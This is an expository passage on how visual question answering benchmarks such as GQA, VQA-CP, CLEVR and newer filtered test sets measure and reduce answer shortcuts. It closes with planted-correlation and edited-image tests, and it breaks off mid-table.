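In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) controlled the answers more closely by generating the questions with a program. They started from the scene graphs of Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. A scene graph is a structured list of an image's objects, with their attributes and relations, such as a red cup on a table. The program produced 22 million questions, each with a sequence of operations that represents its meaning. For "What color is the cup on the table?", the operations could be to find the table, find the cup on it and return the cup's color.

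Because the program records the meaning of each question, Hudson and Manning could compare how often each answer was correct among similar questions and even out those frequencies. They called this smoothing and made its strength adjustable. A question-only LSTM still scored 42.1%, compared with 54.1% for strong VQA models and 89.3% for people. The LSTM's score does not prove that many shortcuts remained, because a model that cannot see the images would score 50% even on perfectly balanced yes/no questions. But the VQA models, which could see the images, scored only 12 points higher than the LSTM and 35 points lower than people.

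Smoothing can only select from what the photographs contain. If almost every rose is red, it can reduce the number of questions about red roses but can't add more blue ones. Kervadec and colleagues therefore kept the uneven answers in their benchmark, GQA-OOD, and scored the rare ones separately. The benchmark groups GQA questions by context and keeps the groups with the most uneven answers. In each group, the rare answers form the "tail" and the common ones the "head". The validation set has 17,163 tail questions and 33,882 head questions. Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on the two without retraining it.

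According to *Visual Question Answering: A Survey on Techniques and Common Trends in Recent Literature* (2023), the models that Kervadec and colleagues tested tended to fail on rare answers, and none of the bias-reduction methods they tried raised accuracy on those answers. A gap in accuracy between common and rare answers is better evidence of a shortcut when the photograph clearly shows the answer, because leaning toward the common answer is reasonable when the photograph is unclear.

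### Changing the priors between training and testing

VQA v2 was balanced, but its training and test data still had similar priors, so a model could gain by learning whatever bias remained. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by re-splitting the data so that the priors differ between training and testing. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

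"Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer" merged the training and validation questions and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. For example, questions that begin "What color is the" form one group if the answer is "white" and another if it is "black". A program then assigned whole groups to the training set or the test set until the test set contained about a third of the data. It chose the training groups to cover as many of the words in the test groups as possible. In the version based on VQA v2, the training set contains 99% of the content words in the test questions, and its 1,000 most common answers cover 96% of the test answers. If the "black" group is in the test set, a model will usually have learned the word "black" in training, but as the answer to questions with other opening words.

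A program that gives the most common training answer for each question opening scored 32.1% on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP. It would have scored zero on VQA-CP if the ten workers had always agreed. A question-only model fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. Among models that also use the image, SAN, an attention model, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%, and MCB fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. SAN scored slightly higher than another model, NMN, on VQA v2 but 2.5 points lower on VQA-CP.

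MCB's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 41.0% on yes/no questions but only from 51.8% to 40.6% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number. Guessing yes or no at random would score at least 50% on yes/no questions, so MCB must often have followed the training prior to the wrong answer. This is strong evidence that MCB relied on the prior, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in practice, where priors seldom reverse this completely.

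Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, later made a general case for this kind of test. They argue that filtering biased examples out of the training data can hide whether a model is able to overcome a bias, especially since some bias always remains. They propose strengthening the bias in the training data instead and testing the model on examples that contradict it. On four language datasets, such splits were harder for models than the original ones, and even harder than test sets people had written to be difficult.

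VQA-CP inspired new models and training methods. Agrawal and colleagues built a model called GVQA, which uses separate components to identify the type of answer from the question and to recognize objects and attributes in the image. For "What color is the dog?", it looks for the dog, recognizes concepts such as "black" and "furry", and outputs the one that is a color. GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP, six points more than SAN, the model it was based on, but it scored about four points less than SAN on VQA v2.

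Most later methods kept the model and changed its training. RUBi, which Cadène, Dancette and colleagues published in 2019, adds a second branch that receives only the question. Training examples that this branch can answer have less influence on the main model, so it learns more from examples where the question isn't enough. The branch isn't used in testing. RUBi scored 47.1% on VQA-CP.

### How simple tricks beat the benchmark

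In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) concluded that such gains were weak evidence of generalization because of three flaws in how researchers used VQA-CP.

Most methods exploited the way VQA-CP was built. Among questions with the same opening words, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in testing, and vice versa. Teney and colleagues include RUBi among these methods because it reduces the model's dependence on the question in general. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so almost all researchers had used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Finally, to check that a method still worked under ordinary conditions, they usually retrained the model on VQA v2, which meant they were testing a different copy of the model, trained on data with more evenly distributed answers.

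To show how much these practices mattered, Teney and colleagues tried deliberately useless methods. One recorded how often each answer followed each question opening in the training data, inverted those frequencies and used them to draw answers at random. It ignored the image and the rest of the question. Another used the UpDown model but always discarded its most probable answer.

A third method, RandImg, resembled published ones more closely. It adds a copy of each training question with a random image and penalizes the model for giving the correct answer a high probability there:

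total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ P(correct answer | question, random image).

The setting λ controls the penalty's strength. If "yes" is the usual training answer to questions that begin "Is there", the penalty teaches the model to give "yes" a low probability when the image doesn't help. Its default then becomes "no", which is usually right in the test set.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The held-out column shows accuracy on 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues set aside from the VQA-CP training data, and the last column shows accuracy for models retrained and tested on VQA v2.

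| Method | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | Test: all | Held-out: all | VQA v2: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| RUBi | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 | 47.1 | – | 61.2 |
| Inverted random answers | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| UpDown, top answer ruled out | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 31.8 |
| UpDown with RandImg, λ = 5 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
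| UpDown with RandImg, λ = 12 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

The random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Ruling out UpDown's top-ranked answer nearly doubled its yes/no accuracy but halved its accuracy on the held-out questions. RandImg with λ = 12 had the highest overall test score. It lowered held-out accuracy by 10.5 points, but the usual practice of retraining on VQA v2 would have shown a loss of only 2.7 points.

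RUBi's advantage over UpDown in this table also comes entirely from yes/no and number questions. It scores slightly lower on the other questions, although the comparison is rough because its developers may have used a different version of the base model. The later results on VQA-CE, where such methods barely helped, support the criticism.

Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful if researchers test a single trained model on both the held-out and the test questions, and concentrate on questions whose answers are hard to guess because they are neither yes/no nor numbers. With λ = 5, RandImg gained 2.0 points on those test questions and lost 2.3 on the held-out ones. Teney and colleagues read such results as a sign of some real improvement, but the evidence is weak when the loss is as large as the gain. For future benchmarks, they recommend several splits with different kinds and degrees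 of change, so that no single trick works on all of them.

### Filtering out questions that need no image

Balancing and re-splitting were designed for models that learned the task from a VQA training set. Vision-language models get much of their knowledge from other data, and many recent benchmarks contain only test questions, so recent repairs mostly delete questions from the test set. The objection that balancing removes useful knowledge is weaker for these deletions, since models aren't meant to learn from the test set.

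*MMGist* filters 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times without the image. They averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU's college-level questions. *MMGist* dropped yes/no questions if more than 80% of the answers were correct, and all other questions if more than 50% were. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the total.

The researchers also removed 4,954 questions that twelve models with access to the images answered correctly more than 90% of the time, because such questions hardly distinguish between models. They then used simple rules, a panel of five models and finally human reviewers to find questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, and deleted another 1,569. The finished benchmark has 7,262 questions. It keeps 96% of the questions in ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, but only 15.7% of those in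 MMMU.

The scores of 27 models fell by 20.3 points on average. This drop doesn't measure how much shortcuts had inflated the original scores, because the pipeline also removed questions that models answered easily with the image. The models' order hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. Twenty-one models moved by at most one place. The largest changes were Claude Haiku 4.5's fall from 18th to 22nd and GPT-5's fall from fifth to eighth.

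A filter of this kind depends on the models used to build it, and it can become outdated. MMMU-Pro started by deleting the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer. But when Asadi and colleagues tested newer models on 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 829 (48%) correctly without the images.

### Pruning VSI-Bench and the random-removal control

Filtering out guessable questions will almost certainly lower blind scores. It is harder to show that the remaining questions depend more on the image, so Brown and colleagues compared their filters with removing the same number of questions at random.

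VSI-Bench-Debiased is a filtered version of VSI-Bench, a set of questions about indoor videos. Each type of question had its own filter, which used only statistics of the answers. For example, one filter considered how close an object's size was to the average for its type. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%).

They tested the result on the LLaVA-Video-7B model they had trained on questions from the same templates. Its blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% and its sighted score from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they instead removed 54% of the questions at random, the gap averaged 12.4 points over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The wider gap therefore came from which questions were removed rather than from having fewer questions.

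The filters also deleted questions on which the video helped. The 12.4-point gap on the original 5,130 questions equals about 636 extra correct answers, and the 16.7-point gap on the remaining 2,362 equals about 394. Deleting 54% of the questions therefore removed about 38% of those extra correct answers.

Brown and colleagues also automated the process with Iterative Bias Pruning. It scores the questions with a version of the Test-set Stress-Test, deletes those easiest to answer without the videos, then scores the rest again, because each deletion changes the statistics that make other questions predictable. At the same 54% removal rate, and working within each question type, it produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points, which is better than random removal but worse than the handwritten filters. A version that ranked all multiple-choice questions together, and all numerical ones together, removed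 19.5% of the questions and left the gap at 12.4 points.

The benefit of filtering depends on the model being tested. The gap grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model specialized in spatial reasoning that had the highest blind score of the seven tested, but shrank by 0.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which had one of the lowest. Filtering also changed what the benchmark measures. It deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues do not present the new set as a replacement for the original. The choice of questions to remove is also somewhat arbitrary, since two versions of their diagnostic, set to remove 200 and 1,000 questions, had only 68 removals in common.

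### B-Clean and the ranking of models

Asadi and colleagues use a much stricter filter called B-Clean. They remove the images, run every model they want to compare, and delete each question that at least one model answers correctly. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this removed 74 to 77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with images, in percent, before and after filtering.

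| Benchmark | Questions left | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 81.0 → 72.8 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 68.8 → 23.2 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

Asadi and colleagues report that filtering changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. The second- and third-place models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first throughout. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models that swapped were 0.4 points apart before filtering and 2.0 points apart afterward, on 514 questions. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

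The swap on MMMU-Pro is larger, but its figures are doubtful. Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores before and after filtering imply that it answered about 884 of the 1,302 deleted questions correctly with the images. It had answered 858 of them correctly without the images. If it also got those 858 right with the images, it answered only about 26 of the other 444 correctly, far fewer than guessing would get. The two scores may therefore come from different test conditions.

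The contrast with MMGist is partly due to the number of models ranked. Swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.5 with three models, but only to 0.9994 with 27. MMGist's models also range from very weak to very strong, which makes their order harder to change.

The two methods also use different rules for deleting questions. MMGist averages 40 blind answers per question, so a few lucky guesses rarely matter and one model's knowledge has limited influence. Many of the other questions it deletes are ones that nearly every model answers correctly with the image, so removing them can hardly change the models' ranking. B-Clean deletes a question if any of the models being ranked answers it correctly without the image, even once. On questions with five options, as in MicroVQA, three models guessing at random would eliminate 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions.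 Adding a fourth model would eliminate more and could change the scores of the first three. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the results only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

B-Clean can also overcorrect. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA questions with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing. If the wording of a set of yes/no questions gave no hint of the answer, a model without the images would still guess about half of them correctly, and B-Clean would delete those. The model's blind guess would be wrong on every remaining question, so it would score zero if it repeated that guess whenever it could not make out the image. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from selecting questions on which the models' blind guesses are wrong.

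Like blind tests, these filters cannot reliably catch multimodal shortcuts such as the racket rule. Deleting questions also cannot add combinations that the dataset lacks, such as rackets beside soccer fields.

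## CLEVR: how a controlled dataset is built and what it showed

Balancing, re-splitting and filtering all depend on existing photographs. Johnson and colleagues avoided this limit in CLEVR by using a program to generate the images and questions. They chose the program's settings so that a model's score would be better evidence of its abilities than a score on photographs.

### The argument for controlled data

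The argument has three premises:

- Knowledge from outside the image does not help a model answer the questions.
- Given the wording of a question, every possible answer is about equally likely.
- The researcher knows which steps lead from the image to the answer.

If these hold, a model must carry out the steps to get a high score, and a researcher can trace a low score to a particular step.

The premises about outside knowledge and wording limit what a model can achieve without the image. For any given wording, such a model can do no better than to choose the most common answer:

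accuracy without the image ≤ max P(answer | wording).

With eight equally common colors, the limit is 12.5%. A model that names 80% of the colors correctly must therefore be using the image.

A model that uses the image does not necessarily carry out the intended steps. The racket rule, for example, uses the image only to detect a racket. The argument therefore also requires that the image contain no other clues to the answer. CLEVR's program gives every object random attributes and discards many questions that have an easier solution, but some easier solutions remain.

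Tracing a model's failure requires knowing the steps needed to answer each question. If two groups of questions require the same steps except for one, and a model does well on one group and badly on the other, the step that differs is the likely cause. CLEVR shows plain geometric shapes because they are easy to recognize, and recognition errors could otherwise hide errors in the other steps.

Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), in *ShapeWorld*, make a similar case from a linguistic perspective. Their program draws colored shapes and generates captions, and a model must judge whether each caption is true. They compare such tasks to unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. Like Johnson and colleagues, they consider generated data a complement to tests on real images.

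### Clip-art scenes and SHAPES

Two earlier datasets satisfied some of these premises. For one of them, by Zhang and colleagues, workers edited cartoon scenes as little as possible to change the answer to a question. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky to change the answer from "yes" to "no". The balanced dataset includes 15,623 of these edited scenes.

A question-only model scored 78.9% on the original questions but 63.3% when Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on the balanced data, slightly less than a program that always answers "no". Both scored above 50% on the balanced data because the VQA scoring rule gives credit for minority answers. A stricter test required the right answer for both scenes in a pair. The researchers' own model, which examined the part of the scene that the question was about, passed this test on 34.7% of pairs after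 training on balanced data and 9.8% after training on the original data.

The edits made the wording much less informative, but people had written the questions freely, so there was no record of the steps each one required. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) came closer to such a record with SHAPES, a dataset that combines 244 yes/no questions, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?", with images of simple colored shapes to make 15,616 image-question pairs. The paper's model breaks each question into operations, such as finding the red shapes and shifting attention upward, and assembles a network from one small part per operation.

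This model scored 90.6% on SHAPES, while a standard network scored 65.3%, barely more than the 63.0% for always choosing the most common answer. Andreas and colleagues considered success on SHAPES necessary but not sufficient for reliable VQA. The dataset was also too small and uniform for detailed comparisons between kinds of questions.

### From a random scene to an image

CLEVR's objects come in three shapes (cube, sphere and cylinder), two sizes, two materials (shiny metal and matte rubber) and eight colors, which makes 96 possible kinds of object. For each image, the program generates a scene graph of three to ten objects with random attributes and positions. While GQA's scene graphs describe existing photographs, CLEVR's program draws each image from its scene graph, so the graph is complete.

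The graphics program Blender then renders the scene, with small random changes to the positions of the camera and lights. Objects may not intersect, and each must be at least partly visible. The centers of any two objects must also be slightly apart in the picture, both horizontally and vertically, so that it is clear which one is farther left.

Spatial words needed an exact definition. In everyday use, "behind" depends on the viewpoint and the context, and Johnson and colleagues found this hard to reproduce. They used a simpler rule. Let *d* be the direction in which the camera points, projected onto the ground, and let *p* be an object's position on the ground. Object *a* is behind object *b* if

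(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) · *d* > 0,

which means that *a* is farther from the camera along that direction. The program defines "in front", "left" and "right" in the same way. Under this rule, an object at the far left of the picture can be "behind" one at the far right, which some people might dispute.

CLEVR assigns object attributes at random, so knowledge of the world doesn't help a model answer its questions. Roses are usually red, for example, but a CLEVR cube has no usual color. Random attributes also make it hard for a model to use one object as a clue to another. A racket in a photograph makes tennis very likely, whereas a sphere in a CLEVR image gives almost no information about the color of the cube next to it.

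### From a program to a question

CLEVR includes a functional program for every question, so the steps needed to answer it are known. The program is a chain of simple functions that computes the answer from the scene graph. Some functions select objects by an attribute or by their relation to another object. Others count objects, read an attribute or compare two values.

One example question in the CLEVR paper is "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" It could be asked about a scene containing the five objects below. The last two columns give made-up positions on the ground, measured to the right and away from the camera.

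| Object | Size | Color | Material | Shape | Right | Away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | yellow | rubber | sphere | 1 | 3 |
| B | large | red | metal | cube | 4 | 1 |
| C | small | cyan | rubber | cube | −2 | 2 |
| D | large | gray | metal | sphere | 3 | 4 |
| E | small | yellow | metal | cylinder | −1 | 0 |

The program for this question has eight functions:

1. *Scene* returns all the objects: A, B, C, D and E.
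2. *Filter color (yellow)* keeps A and E.
3. *Filter shape (sphere)* keeps A.
4. *Unique* confirms that exactly one object is left and passes on A.
5. *Relate (right)* returns the objects to the right of A, which are B and D.
6. *Filter shape (cube)* keeps B.
7. *Unique* confirms that exactly one object is left and passes on B.
8. *Query color* returns "red".

The program's last function determines the type of question, here a color query. Because the program computes the answer, ten workers do not have to agree on one, and a person's answer that differs from the program's counts as a mistake.

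Johnson and colleagues generated the million questions from 90 question families. Each family has a program with blanks and, on average, four sentences with matching blanks. The most complex families have 19 blanks. The researchers wrote one or two sentences per family and had online workers rephrase them. The generator fills the blanks with words such as "yellow" or leaves them empty, and it varies the vocabulary with synonyms such as "ball" for "sphere".

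Some ways of filling in a question's blanks would reveal the answer. *CLEVR Question Generation*, the guide to the software, gives the example "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" In that family of questions, the blank for the size of the object being asked about must stay empty. Another constraint requires two descriptions to refer to different sets of objects, which rules out "Are there an equal number of spheres and balls?"

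### Discarding questions and evening out the answers

Many ways of filling the blanks produce unsuitable questions. Johnson and colleagues call a question ill-posed if one of its descriptions does not identify exactly one object. If the scene above had a second cube to the right of the yellow sphere, "the cube" would be ambiguous, and *unique* would report an error. A question is degenerate if part of it is unnecessary. If the cyan cube were removed, the red one would be the only cube in the scene, and a model could find it without using the sphere or the relation.

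Later work on CLEVR scenes shows how easily ill-posed questions arise. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) generated 600 new questions about these scenes from templates, with a check for ambiguity. A second check against the scene graphs flagged 138 questions, 93 of them because a description fit more than one object. Only 56 of the 150 questions about spatial relations remained.

The size question in the software guide has eight blanks that the generator may fill, which allow about 140,000 combinations per scene. Trying them all would take too long, so the generator fills the blanks one at a time and abandons a partial question as soon as it cannot work. If the scene has no sphere, for example, it drops every question that starts from a sphere.

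The ban on degenerate questions has exceptions. In a version of the generator that the first author posted on GitHub under the username jcjohnson, unnecessary relations can make up about a tenth of the candidates at a given step.

The last stage is meant to make answers harder to guess from a question's wording. For each family, the generator counts how often each answer has occurred and discards new questions whose answers are already too common, a method called rejection sampling. In the posted version, it discards a question if its answer has occurred more than 1.1 times as often as the second most common answer. Suppose a family has produced 100 questions with the answer "yes" and 90 with "no". The limit is 1.1 × 90, or 99, so the generator discards the next "yes" question but would keep a "no" question.

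The generator also discards a question if its answer is more than five times as common as the median answer, with a median below five treated as five. When many answers are possible, this still allows imbalance, because two answers can stay about equally common while both become several times as common as most of the others. Counting questions are the most imbalanced, because a scene has at most ten objects and most descriptions fit only a few of them. Johnson and colleagues write that their sampling moves these answers toward equal frequency but does not enforce it.

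CLEVR has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are unique. The training set has 70,000 images, and the validation and test sets have 15,000 each. About 12% of the distinct test questions also appear in the training set, but with different images, so memorizing the training answers helps little. Johnson and colleagues published the scene graphs and programs for the training and validation images, along with the software, so others can sort the questions by the steps they require or generate new questions.

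### What the models of 2016 could do

Johnson and colleagues trained representative models of the time on CLEVR. One baseline gave the most common training answer for each type of question, and another was an LSTM that received only the question. The other models also received the image and combined it with the question in different ways. An attention model based on SAN performed best. To measure human accuracy, the researchers took the majority answer of three online workers on each of 5,500 test questions.

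The table gives accuracy in percent, taken from the summary of results in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017). The "LSTM with image" model joins the image and question features without attention.

| Type of question | Most common answer | Question-only LSTM | LSTM with image | Attention model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query an attribute | 36.0 | 36.8 | 49.3 | 85.3 | 95.0 |
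| Compare attributes | 51.3 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 96.0 |
| Existence | 50.2 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| Count | 34.6 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 52.2 | 86.7 |
| Compare numbers | 51.0 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 73.5 | 86.5 |
| All | 41.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 | 68.5 | 92.6 |

The overall scores on CLEVR resemble those on photographs. The question-only LSTM is only 5.5 points behind the LSTM with image, a smaller gap than the one between the question-only network and the best model in the 2015 VQA paper. But on CLEVR, one can compare the question-only LSTM's score on each type of question with guessing. On attribute queries, it scored about 50% for size, 13% for color, 51% for material and 33% for shape, while guessing among two sizes, eight colors, two materials and three shapes would score 50%, 12.5%, 50% and 33%. The wording of these questions therefore gave the LSTM almost no help, and the attention model's 81%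 on color must come from the image.

The control was less successful for existence, counting and number comparison, where the question-only LSTM scored 7 to 19 points higher than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Differences in the length of the descriptions probably explain part of this. For these questions, the right baseline for an image model is the LSTM's score rather than chance. The attention model scored only about 4 points higher than the LSTM on number comparisons, and on questions about whether two numbers are equal it scored lower, at 60% compared with 63%.

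The clearest failure was in comparing attributes, as in "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?" All the models scored close to 50%, including the attention model, although it was good at naming the attributes of a single object. Its accuracy on material queries was 88%. If it had identified the materials of two objects with that accuracy, made independent errors and then compared them, it would have been right whenever both materials were right or both were wrong:

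0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79.

Poor recognition can explain a fall in accuracy to about 79%, but not to 50%. Either the model failed to compare the two objects, or it could not find and keep track of both.

A second contrast is between selecting objects by position and selecting them by a shared attribute. The programs for "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" and "What color is the cube that is the same size as the sphere?" each have seven functions and differ only in this relation. On queries with one relation, the attention model scored 93% when the relation was spatial and 78% when it was a shared attribute. On counting questions, it scored 55% and 46%.

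Johnson and colleagues suggest that questions about a shared attribute require memory, because the model must retain the sphere's size while checking the cubes. Part of the gap could also arise because some spatial questions are too easy, since a model can sometimes find an object from its absolute position in the picture.

The third contrast is between programs that form a single chain of steps and programs that branch. "How many cubes are right of the sphere that is left of the red thing?" requires a single chain. "How many cubes are right of the sphere and left of the red thing?" requires two branches. The model must find the objects right of the sphere, separately find those left of the red thing, and count the cubes that are in both sets. The two questions mention the same objects and relations in almost the same words.

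For attribute queries with two spatial relations, the attention model scored 92% on chains and 74% on branching questions. For counting questions, it scored 55% on chains and 48% on branching questions, where it did no better than the question-only LSTM. The branching program in the example has 11 functions and the chain has nine, so the extra steps may explain some of the difference.

Johnson and colleagues also changed the generator's color settings between training and testing to see whether models could recognize new combinations of color and shape.

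### From a failing step to its cause

CLEVR showed that the attention model failed at comparing attributes, and a later experiment traced part of the failure to the model's last stage, which turns the result of the attention steps into an answer. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) retrained the model and changed only that stage. It scored 50 to 56% on the four kinds of attribute comparison with a linear last stage, and 70 to 72% with a small neural network instead. This contradicted Johnson and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once.

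One possible reason is that equality is the negation of XOR. If 0 stands for rubber and 1 for metal, "same material" is true for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no threshold on a weighted sum of the two inputs can separate these cases from (0, 1) and (1, 0). However, this may not explain the original result, because the CLEVR paper describes its attention model as already ending in a small neural network.

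Santoro and colleagues raised the same kind of attention model to 75.4% on attribute comparisons by tuning its settings and training all its parts together, including the image network, so attention evidently did not prevent a model from comparing objects. Their own network, designed to process every pair of image regions, scored 97.1% on these comparisons, and models like it soon answered nearly all of CLEVR's questions correctly. Researchers can use the programs behind CLEVR's questions to identify the step at which a model fails, but they need experiments on the model to find out why.

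Researchers still use CLEVR in this way. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of CLEVR counting questions about the same scene into new questions, such as one asking for the sum of the two counts. They tested two open vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: stating the two counts from the image, working out the answer from the correct counts without the image, and answering the whole question directly from the image.

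Qwen2.5-VL-7B stated both counts correctly for 56.3% of the questions and calculated the right answer for 94.5% when given the counts, but it answered only 37.5% correctly from the image. It had succeeded at both separate tasks for 46.1% of the questions it got wrong from the image, so neither its counting nor its arithmetic explains these errors. Across the study's models and datasets, which also included charts, training a model to write down the relevant visual information before answering corrected more than 90% of such errors. The models had probably failed because they did not work through the steps when they had to answer immediately.

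The results for the other model, Molmo2-O-7B, show that it is also risky to infer from a correct answer that a model followed the intended steps. It answered 32.4% of the questions correctly from the image but stated both counts correctly for only 20.9%, so it must have answered some questions correctly without reporting both counts correctly. This could easily happen with comparisons. If an image contains six cubes and two spheres, a model that counts only five cubes can still tell that there are more cubes than spheres.

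### Why photographs could not have isolated these failures

The models' failure to compare attributes was visible on CLEVR because they scored about 50%, the level expected by chance. In the 2015 VQA dataset, always answering "yes" earns 71% on yes/no questions. A model that could not compare two objects might have scored well above 50% there by favoring common answers, and its score would have been indistinguishable from partial success at comparing.

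Outside knowledge would also have made the results harder to interpret. A model could correctly answer "Is the fire truck the same color as the stop sign?" without using the image, because both are usually red. A wrong answer could come from failing to recognize either object, from a fire truck of an unusual color, or from a faulty comparison. CLEVR's simple shapes and random colors remove most of these possibilities.

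Photographic datasets also had too few suitable questions. Andreas and colleagues note that most questions about natural images required only one or two pieces of information. The networks they derived from the VQA questions were at most three operations deep, compared with five for SHAPES. To repeat the contrast between chains and branches, a researcher would have needed thousands of photographs with the right objects in the right positions, and pairs of questions that differed mainly in structure. The workers who wrote the VQA questions had no reason to produce such pairs, and without programs a researcher would have had to find them by reading the questions.

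Researchers can use GQA's programs to sort questions about photographs by the steps they require. *StateSight* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can reconstruct spatial layouts, describes CLEVR and GQA as establishing the value of generated data for finding specific weaknesses. But GQA's questions depend on people's annotations of the photographs, which can omit objects, and a model tested on GQA can still use the fact that grass is usually green.

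## Planted correlations and edited images as tests of a model

A researcher who controls a dataset's settings can also plant a correlation in it that works as a shortcut. The researcher trains a model on data where the correlation holds, then tests it on data where the correlation is reversed. Another method tests the model without changing the training data, using counterfactual images that each differ from another image in one chosen factor.

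### Changing one factor

Both methods hold everything else fixed, change one factor and measure how the answers change. The effect of the factor on a given answer is

effect = P(answer | factor on) − P(answer | factor off).

Suppose a researcher has 100 pictures of soccer fields and makes two versions of each, one with a tennis racket in front and one with a suitcase in the same place. When asked about the sport in the background, a model answers "tennis" for 60 of the pictures with a racket and 5 of those with a suitcase. The effect of the racket is 60% − 5% = 55 percentage points. It should be zero, because the correct answer is "soccer" for every picture.

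Using pairs makes the estimate more precise. If the racket changed 57 answers to "tennis" and 2 away from it, the standard error of the 55-point effect would be √(57 + 2 − 55²/100)/100, or about 5 points.

Some changes to an image should have a large effect on the model's answer. If a researcher replaced the soccer field with a tennis court, the probability of "tennis" should rise from about 0 to about 1. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand whether a change alters the correct answer. The change should also be small, because replacing a whole X-ray, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, can show that a model uses the image but not which part it uses.

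### Planting correlations in CLEVR

Johnson and colleagues planted a correlation between color and shape in a test now known as CoGenT (compositional generalization test). They generated new CLEVR training images in which every cube was gray, blue, brown or yellow and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. Spheres could have any of the eight colors. They tested models trained on these images on new images with the same palettes and on images with the cube and cylinder palettes swapped, so that a cube could be red but never gray.

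On color questions about cubes and cylinders, the attention model scored 85% with the familiar palettes and 51% with the swapped ones. On questions about the material of the same shapes, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy did not fall.

Questions about color and material both require a model to find an object and identify one of its attributes. If the model had failed to find or recognize red cubes, its accuracy on material should have fallen about as much as its accuracy on color. The spheres provide a second control. All the models named the spheres' colors about equally well in both tests, although the cubes and cylinders around them had changed. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned which colors go with which shapes.

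The comparison between color and material slightly exaggerates the difference, because guessing is easier with two materials than with eight colors. The attention model kept 78% of its above-chance accuracy on material and 53% on color, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the loss to the models' failure to represent color and shape separately. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. A model that had learned the palettes but couldn't see the image could answer "What color is the cube?" correctly about 25% of the time in the first test and never in the second. Comparing accuracy on questions that name the shape with accuracy on questions that only mention a "thing" would show how much the word "cube" matters. The attention model did not rely entirely on the palettes, since it would then have scored zero on the swapped colors.

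In CoGenT, shape is the misleading clue to an object's color. CLEVR-Hans, an image classification dataset that Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting introduced in *Right for the Right Concept* (2021), makes color the misleading clue. One class consists of scenes that contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always gray in the training and validation images for this class, but it can be any color in the test images. A standard convolutional network classified nearly all the validation images correctly but did much worse on the test images. The cube's color does not change the correct class, so the new colors would not have affected a model that had learned the intended rule.

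### Editing familiar objects

Edited images can be used to test commercial vision-language models, which outside researchers cannot retrain with different color palettes. Vo and colleagues tested five leading models from early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) on edited pictures of things whose usual form the models had learned. For instance, they used an image generator to add a leg to each of 23 birds and 68 mammals, then asked, "How many legs does this animal have?"

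The models first identified the subjects of 66 unedited images and answered counting or similar questions about them, all without error. The table gives their average results on the main test, in percent. The "expected" answer is the one that fits the familiar version or, for the grids, the surrounding pattern.

| Subject | Change | Correct | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
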